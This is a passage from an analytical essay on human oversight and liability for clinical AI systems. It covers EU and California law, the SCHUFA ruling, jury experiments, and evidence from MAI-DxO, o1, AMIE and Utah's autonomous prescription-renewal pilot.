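- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
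- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A hospital that penalises a physician for rejecting the system's advice would struggle to show that she has the authority to override it. But the Act sets no minimum review time or minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. It also relies partly on awareness, which offers limited protection, as the trained physicians in the first Lahore trial still did worse with flawed advice.

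The EU has postponed these duties. For the high-risk uses that the Act lists, which include credit scoring, decisions to dismiss workers, pricing of health insurance and emergency triage, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

The discharge agent may not count as high-risk. Medical software is generally high-risk under the Act if an outside body has to assess it under EU device law. Software that informs treatment decisions usually needs that assessment, while software that only stores or transmits records doesn't. Software that selects what the next doctor will read in a summary falls somewhere between the two. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed removing medical devices from the Act's directly applicable high-risk requirements and regulating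 their AI mainly through device law.

### When a recommendation counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two, a person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for health data.

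In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-rating agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score for her, and she asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

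The Court of Justice held that SCHUFA made an automated decision by producing the score if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the borrower's legal protection, because SCHUFA could say it had made no decision and the bank could not explain a score it hadn't calculated.

Suppose a company's software scores patients for scarce places in a rehabilitation clinic, and the clinic's staff refuse nearly everyone below a cutoff. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the score itself might count as the decision, even though a member of staff signs each refusal. The test is how heavily staff rely on the score, regardless of how accurate it is. But the judgment concerned a credit score from a separate company, and courts would still have to decide how far it extends to drafts produced within a hospital.

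California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, makes a similar distinction for employees. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies "primarily" on the system, a person must corroborate the decision. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars the employer from using the output if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also give the employee a written notice, and she can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.

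The law's weak point is that it lets a reviewer corroborate a recommendation using only the data behind it. Suppose a hospital's attendance software recommends dismissing a nurse for three missed shifts. The reviewer may consult her supervisor or her personnel file, but doesn't have to. The software's data would confirm that she was absent, but not that her supervisor had approved the leave by email. The reviewer has to look beyond those data to catch the omission, just as a physician has to look beyond the draft.

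The law doesn't define "primarily relies", which will probably lead to lawsuits, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. In a dispute, once someone shows that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it either did not primarily rely on the system or followed the rules. This should give employers a reason to keep evidence of real reviews. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, but the state's labor commissioner or a public prosecutor can also sue for punitive damages and legal fees. An earlier, broader bill, which the governor vetoed in 2025, would also have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

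### When the expert follows a wrong draft or rejects a right one

In US malpractice law, a physician is generally liable if she gave worse care than a reasonably competent colleague would have given and this harmed the patient. Signing an order for the wrong dose doesn't automatically prove negligence, but blaming the software that wrote it is a poor defence if she could easily have looked up the right dose. If she is a hospital employee, the hospital is usually liable too.

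No court appears to have published a ruling on a physician who followed a language model's wrong draft, so the best evidence on how jurors might react comes from experiments. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the physician had accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. But when it recommended an unusual dose, participants did not similarly favour physicians who rejected the advice and gave the standard dose.

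Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested a case closer to rejecting a right draft. They asked 1,334 US adults about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality and was being sued. The share who sided with the patient depended on what the AI had found:

| Missed abnormality | The AI missed it too | The AI had flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding in the brain | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

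Telling participants how often the AI was wrong tended to help the radiologist, which makes sense because ignoring a warning looks more reasonable if the software often raises false alarms. In a later experiment by the same group, about three-quarters of participants sided with the patient if the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, with the AI's result, compared with about half if the radiologist had looked both before and after seeing it. Judging a case before seeing the AI's result may therefore protect physicians legally as well as helping them resist wrong advice.

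These participants read short descriptions, without the expert witnesses, judge's instructions and discussion of a real trial. If real jurors react similarly, a physician has a personal reason to accept a doubtful recommendation. If she overrides the AI and is wrong, the log contains the warning she ignored, whereas if she accepts a wrong recommendation, the software made the same mistake. This pressure could lead her to catch fewer of the AI's errors, even though the law expects her to judge independently.

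### When no expert saw the case

If a workflow sends a message that nobody has reviewed, there may be no physician whose conduct a court can examine, so responsibility shifts toward the organisation. A small Canadian case from 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, shows this. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. According to CalMatters, California law also prohibits anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused harm autonomously.

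But a company can still blame the professional who failed to stop the error. If the family sued the vendor of the discharge agent over the warfarin dose, the vendor could argue that the physician's failure to correct the draft was a superseding cause, a later event that ends the vendor's own liability. A California bill, AB 2575, would have barred this defence for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed a clinical decision-support system, but the governor vetoed it in September 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), he considered the bill's "solely based on" standard of evidence impractical. He also objected to another part of the bill, which protected workers from retaliation for following or overriding AI, saying that the state's labor commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. After the veto, vendors can still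 make the superseding-cause argument, but courts don't have to accept it.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to hold the vendor liable. It treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence. If the defect and someone else's mistake together caused the harm, that person's mistake doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient. A physician's oversight would therefore not by itself protect the vendor of a defective agent, although the patient would still have to show that the agent was defective.

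### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls a person in the ward physician's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human can absorb the blame, even if they had little control, and this protects the system and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where public accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes more than the confusing instruments and faulty valve.

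In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. Uber disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and relied on the safety driver to intervene. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

However, investigators said the driver was also streaming a television show on her phone. The person nearest to an accident can still be at fault, and a rule that always excused the reviewer would remove one of her reasons to check. Matching responsibility to control would address Elish's concern better. The physician can answer for an error she had the time and information to find. The hospital should answer for a workflow that gave her fifteen seconds per summary, and the vendor for a misleading draft.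 Courts can already divide responsibility this way, but they need evidence of what each party knew and controlled, and the hospital and vendor hold most of it.

*Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* reports interviews with 25 physicians and nurses in Germany. One nurse liked the idea of automatic coordination but still wanted to know what the system had done. Knowing this may not protect her. If she learns of an action only after it has taken effect, she had no control over it, yet a hospital could later ask why she didn't respond. She also needs the power to stop or reverse the action, and a clear rule about who is responsible until she has seen it.

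### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad tools

Ben Green (2022) makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies that call for such oversight and argued that people are mostly unable to provide it as the policies expect. He also argued that the policies give governments a reason to adopt faulty or controversial tools, since officials can answer any criticism by pointing to the person overseeing the tool. Cigna's 1.2-second reviews show how this could happen in a private company.

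Green's evidence comes mostly from older prediction tools, such as risk scores in criminal courts, where a judge can't look up whether a defendant will commit another crime. His conclusion may be too pessimistic for reviews in which the expert can check the output, as when a physician looks up a warfarin dose. Advanced radiology residents likewise resisted wrong risk estimates when they had written findings to check them against. Even when reviewers miss many errors, oversight rules give patients somebody to appeal to and courts a duty to enforce.

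Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works, before it adopts the system. The public should then be able to review and reject the plan. A hospital could supply much of that evidence by planting errors in a pilot and reporting how many its physicians catch under their normal workload. A large hospital could afford this more easily than a small clinic, so regulators might have to accept results from similar clinics or pay for shared tests. If physicians caught only one wrong dose in five, the hospital would have to improve the review or the agent before it could count their signatures as a safeguard.

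## The case for letting the system decide alone

If physicians caught only one wrong dose in five, a hospital could also stop requiring their signature and let the agent act alone. Supporters point out that language models working alone now beat physicians on many diagnostic tests. A reviewer who is less accurate than the system can make the results worse by changing right answers to wrong ones. Physicians are also scarce, so requiring one to see every case leaves some patients without care.

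The scarcity argument holds even if review makes every reviewed case safer. Suppose 100 patients in a rural district need care this week, and the only physician has time to review 30 cases. Suppose also that 5% of patients suffer serious harm when the system treats them alone, 3% when she reviews their treatment, and 10% when they get no care.

| Rule | Expected number of patients harmed |
|---|---|
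| The physician must review every case, so 70 patients go without care | 0.9 + 7.0 = 7.9 |
| The system treats all 100 alone | 5.0 |
| The physician reviews 30 and the system treats 70 alone | 0.9 + 3.5 = 4.4 |

Requiring review for every patient does worst here, but it would do better than letting the system treat everyone alone if fewer than about 6% of the untreated patients came to harm. The case for letting the system decide alone is therefore strong where the alternative is no care, and much weaker where the patient would only wait a day.

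### Systems against physicians

On 22 October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One ranks the likely diagnoses, another argues against the leading one, and a third vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little. An earlier preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), explains the method. The panel starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second model, the gatekeeper, holds the case file and reveals only what the panel asks for. If the file lacks a result, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible one. A third model judges whether the diagnosis is close enough to the correct one that treatment would be largely the same.

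IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the main results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Generalist physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency patients | 80.3% | 46.8% |

In the preprint, Nori and colleagues barred 21 physicians from using any outside help, and the physicians averaged about 20% on 56 of the journal's cases. The newer comparison is fairer because its physicians could consult reference works, and the gap is still large. But each physician worked alone, whereas specialists or teams usually handle such complex cases (UA.News, *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*).

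The journal's cases include no healthy patients, so they can't show how often the system flags a disease the patient doesn't have. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients, ten of whom have a rare disease. A system that flags the disease in eight of those ten, and in 5% of the other patients, will flag about 58 people, about 50 of whom don't have it.

The emergency cases are closer to ordinary care, but the hospital had admitted all the patients, and the set leaves out anyone who went straight to intensive care, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the records corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, so some answers that the study counted as wrong may have been right, and some it counted as right may have been wrong.

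Most of the accuracy comes from the underlying model. GPT-5 with a short prompt solved 78.9% of the complex cases, according to UA.News. The panel raised that by about four percentage points and cut the estimated cost of testing from $8,400 to about $5,400 per case. It did not significantly change accuracy or cost in the emergency cases.

*Science* published a study of OpenAI's o1 models on 30 April, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), describes a test on 79 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers gave o1 and two experienced physicians the same written records from three points in each patient's stay. Two other physicians scored the lists of possible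 diagnoses without knowing whether o1 or a physician had written them.

| Exact or very close diagnosis on the list | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| After the emergency physician's assessment | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

o1 correctly diagnosed nine more patients than the better of the two physicians on arrival, and three more on admission. Two physicians are too few to represent emergency doctors in general, and neither could see or examine the patients. Brodeur and colleagues also note that emergency decisions are more about who needs what care, and where, than about naming the disease.

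The word "superhuman" in the title is an overstatement. In another experiment, an earlier version, o1-preview, did not list significantly more of the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss than physicians did. Many of the physicians' scores also came from earlier studies, so those physicians and the model did not take the tests under the same conditions.

The preprint contains some of the best evidence that adding a physician can lower accuracy. On six written cases from an earlier trial, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. Physicians who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, hardly better than those who couldn't, who scored 74%. The physicians with access wrote their own answers and could ignore GPT-4, so the comparison didn't quite test how physicians do when they review its drafts.

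Nobody in the MAI-DxO comparison reviewed the system's answers either. Given the system's accuracy on emergency cases, a reviewer would have to be about four times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one to avoid lowering it. A physician who spoiled 10% of the right answers would need to fix 41% of the wrong ones. Physicians working alone solved 46.8% of all the emergency cases, but they would probably solve a smaller share of those the system gets wrong, because these tend to be harder.

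### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Real patients have tried AMIE, the Google system that had earlier helped cardiologists, at a primary care clinic of the same Boston hospital. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), a preprint later published in *The Lancet*, describes the study. Patients typed answers to AMIE's questions up to five days before an urgent appointment, and AMIE then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. A physician watched every conversation on a shared screen and had to stop it if anyone was in immediate danger, AMIE distressed the patient, the advice could cause harm or the patient asked to end it.

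The researchers analysed 98 conversations, and none had to be stopped. By the 3/n rule used earlier for sampled drafts, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate of stops is roughly 3% (3/98). A clinic with 10,000 such conversations a year could therefore have up to about 300 stopped.

The upper limit is even higher for either version of AMIE alone, at about 6%. The researchers replaced the underlying model with a faster one after 50 conversations, so each version has only about 50 clean conversations.

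A conversation that the supervisor didn't stop could still contain a mistake. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports one hallucination and five cases that needed clarification. The preprint mentions only three remarks by supervisors, one of which corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. One patient seemed more anxious after AMIE listed lymphoma, a blood cancer, as a possibility. The supervisor spoke with every patient straight afterward and could correct any errors, but an autonomous system would not have this check.

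The clinic also chose fairly safe cases, excluding patients who were pregnant, had mental health problems or needed emergency care. Even so, two of the 114 people who started a conversation wanted to discuss an excluded problem instead of the reason on their booking. An autonomous AMIE would have to detect such cases itself. None of the patients needed emergency care, so the study doesn't show whether AMIE would send an emergency patient there in time.

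AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first suggestion was right in 56%. Physicians who didn't know the source found no clear difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value. The clinicians had met the patients and could read AMIE's conversation, while AMIE had no examination findings or medical records. No patient received AMIE's treatment plans, so the study tested how AMIE interviews patients under supervision, not how it would treat them on its own.

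### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further with a simpler task. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which a system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the patient confirms that they are in Utah, and the system checks their prescription history and asks about their health. It then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a physician. Each renewal costs the patient $4. The pilot excludes pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injections, and the system can only extend existing prescriptions, for 30, 60 or 90 days.

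The pilot reduces physician review in stages. Physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals before a pharmacy receives them and those of the next 1,000 patients afterward, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. (Becker's describes the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would mean far more review.) Later renewals will go out without physician review unless the system refers the case. On Liu and Liu's gradient, the pilot moves from A2 to A3 at the end of the first phase, when physicians stop approving renewals before the pharmacy receives them.

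Doctronic's pre-launch evidence came from a different task. The company compared its system with clinicians in 500 urgent-care cases and reported that the treatment plans matched in 99.2% of them. The diagnoses agreed in about four out of five cases, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Different diagnoses can lead to the same treatment, but the size of the gap suggests a lenient definition of matching plans. Neither figure measures how well the system recognises a patient who should stop taking a drug.

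The state published the first five months' results in May. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget. It referred the other 28% to a physician, and reviewers considered 69% of these referrals appropriate. In 1,000 requests, that would mean:

| What the system did | Physicians agreed | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
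| Recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65 |
| Referred the case (280) | 193 | 87 |

The 65 renewals matter most for safety because, in the second phase, they would reach a pharmacy before any physician looked at them. Some of the disagreements may concern only the length of a prescription, and the physician may sometimes be wrong. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and people who see a recommendation first tend to defer to it, so the true rate of unsuitable renewals could be higher than 9%.

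The sample was also small. Even if each of the 250 patients in the first phase had made one request, the plausible range for the 91% figure would be about 86% to 94%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase and that the state had begun an independent review. Utah's medical licensing board has asked the state to suspend the pilot.

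### What a system working alone may miss

Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, objects in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that prescription renewals are less routine than they look. A patient may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician has to judge whether the drug is causing it. A patient might also want to stop a drug that makes them dizzy, even if the guidelines favour taking it. Tests that score only the diagnosis don't measure how a system handles such a preference.

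Missing records are easier to fix than the lack of an examination. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to the record held by the patient's usual provider. It rightly compares the system with usual practice, since prescribers don't always have the full record when they renew drugs either. Thomas Buckley, co-first author on the o1 study, says in TechTarget's *AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains critical* that models are still very far from reproducing everything in a physician's reasoning. But he thinks an autonomous agent could see patients first where primary care is scarce, and refer those who need a physician.

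A single system can also repeat one mistake across a whole state. If it renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and overlooks a drug interaction that affects one patient in 500, it will make 20 dangerous renewals a month. If 100 physicians shared the same work equally and five of them didn't know about the interaction, they would make about one. Once somebody notices the system's mistake, one correction fixes it everywhere, whereas each physician has to learn separately. So a system that makes fewer errors overall can still be riskier if nobody is monitoring it.

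Accountability is weaker in some ways too. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its system to a physician's standard, so an injured patient has someone to claim against. But according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Utah has agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against the company if it keeps to its contract. The system also has no licence that could be revoked for carelessness, as a physician's can. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

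### The cost of extra tests

Letting models decide alone could also make care more expensive. For a study in *NEJM AI*, researchers gave 20 general-purpose models 200 notes from outpatient and emergency visits and used Medicare rates to price the care the models recommended. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* reports an average of $314 per visit, compared with $97 for the physicians' plans. Physicians ordered no tests in two-thirds of the visits, but the models added tests in 45% to 79% of those visits, depending on the model. Telling the models to save money reduced the difference but didn't eliminate it.

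Extra tests have medical drawbacks as well. One of the tests the models chose most often, the comprehensive metabolic panel, measures 14 substances. If each normal range covers 95% of healthy people and the results are independent, about half of healthy patients will have at least one abnormal result (1 − 0.95^14), which may lead to more tests.

The study has clear limits. The models saw only the notes, so they may have ordered tests to answer questions that the physician had settled by looking at the patient. Other language models extracted and priced the orders. No patient received the recommended care, so the study can't show whether it would have helped. Still, nearly a fifth of the models' plans followed guidelines and included something the physician had left out.

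By contrast, MAI-DxO's tests cost an estimated half to a third as much as the physicians'. The types of cases probably explain much of the difference between these findings. Patients with a mysterious illness need many tests, so choosing them well saves money, while most patients at an ordinary visit need none. Microsoft also designed its panel to question expensive tests. Cost depends heavily on the task and the design, so a hospital has to measure it for the action it wants to automate.

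### Does support slide into replacement?

Critics of these systems argue that the choice between support and autonomy is partly an illusion, because workload and cost will erode expert review whatever the rules require. Cigna's 1.2-second reviews are the clearest example. Cost could have the same effect in Utah, where the fee for a renewal is $4. If a physician's time costs $150 an hour, the whole fee pays for 96 seconds, and a company could not keep reviewing every renewal carefully for long.

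The AMIE study offers weaker support. In 16 of 60 completed surveys, the clinicians had no chance to read the conversation or its summary before the appointment. But research staff had to email them these documents, so delays may explain this as much as workload. The clinicians also still saw the patients themselves, so AMIE's suggestions didn't become the decision by default.

Other evidence goes against a general slide. Stanford's physicians left the drafts unused in 43% of discharges, Penda's officers ignored much good advice, and emergency doctors opened an optional tool less often as their shifts went on. In these cases the expert had to act to use the system's output. The danger is greater where the output takes effect unless the expert objects, or where a manager uses the time saved to assign the expert more cases to sign. The claim is plausible for some workflows but unproven as a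 general rule, because no study appears to have followed one workflow for years to see how review time changes as volume grows.

Utah announced in advance when physicians would withdraw from its pilot, so the pilot is not really a slide toward letting the system decide alone. Its weakness is that the threshold for withdrawal is a number of patients rather than an error rate. By contrast, Microsoft plans a hospital study comparing MAI-DxO's recommendations with doctors' decisions while patients receive their usual care. *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) reports that the company's AI chief nonetheless expects major deployments in 2027, which leaves little time to learn from the results.

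### Evidence for moving one action

Suppose a clinic wants to let a system renew one blood-pressure drug for 90 days without prior approval. The clinic would first fix the model version, the eligible patients and the reasons for referral. Physicians would then decide several hundred consecutive requests before seeing the system's decisions. A second group of physicians would review the system's recommendations for the same requests. Independent judges could then compare the system alone, physicians alone and physicians reviewing the system. If review adds errors or makes no useful difference, the clinic has a case for removing it.

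Several hundred requests are too few to rule out rare harms. If the clinic will accept at most one serious error in 1,000 renewals, it needs about 3,000 carefully checked cases with no serious errors, or about 4,700 with one. Utah's first two phases would cover 1,250 patients, which could rule out a rate above about one in 400 if no serious error occurred. The clinic should also add test cases with a rash, a new pregnancy or a dangerous interaction, because a few hundred ordinary requests may include hardly any.

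The next step would be a randomized trial that compares approval before the renewal with a check afterward. It should count patients who ran out of medicine while waiting as well as those who received the wrong one, since the main argument for autonomy is access. If 2% of patients normally have a bad outcome, showing that autonomy raises this by less than half a percentage point would take roughly 12,000 patients in each group. A state or a large pharmacy chain could run a trial of that size, which is too large for one clinic.

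A good result would justify autonomy for that drug, those patients and that version of the system. The clinic would still need physicians to take referrals and check a random sample of renewals, and a pharmacist who can hold a doubtful one. It should also decide beforehand at what error rate it would go back to requiring approval for every case. A different action, such as raising the dose, would need its own evidence, because a mistake could do much more harm than another month of a drug the patient already takes.
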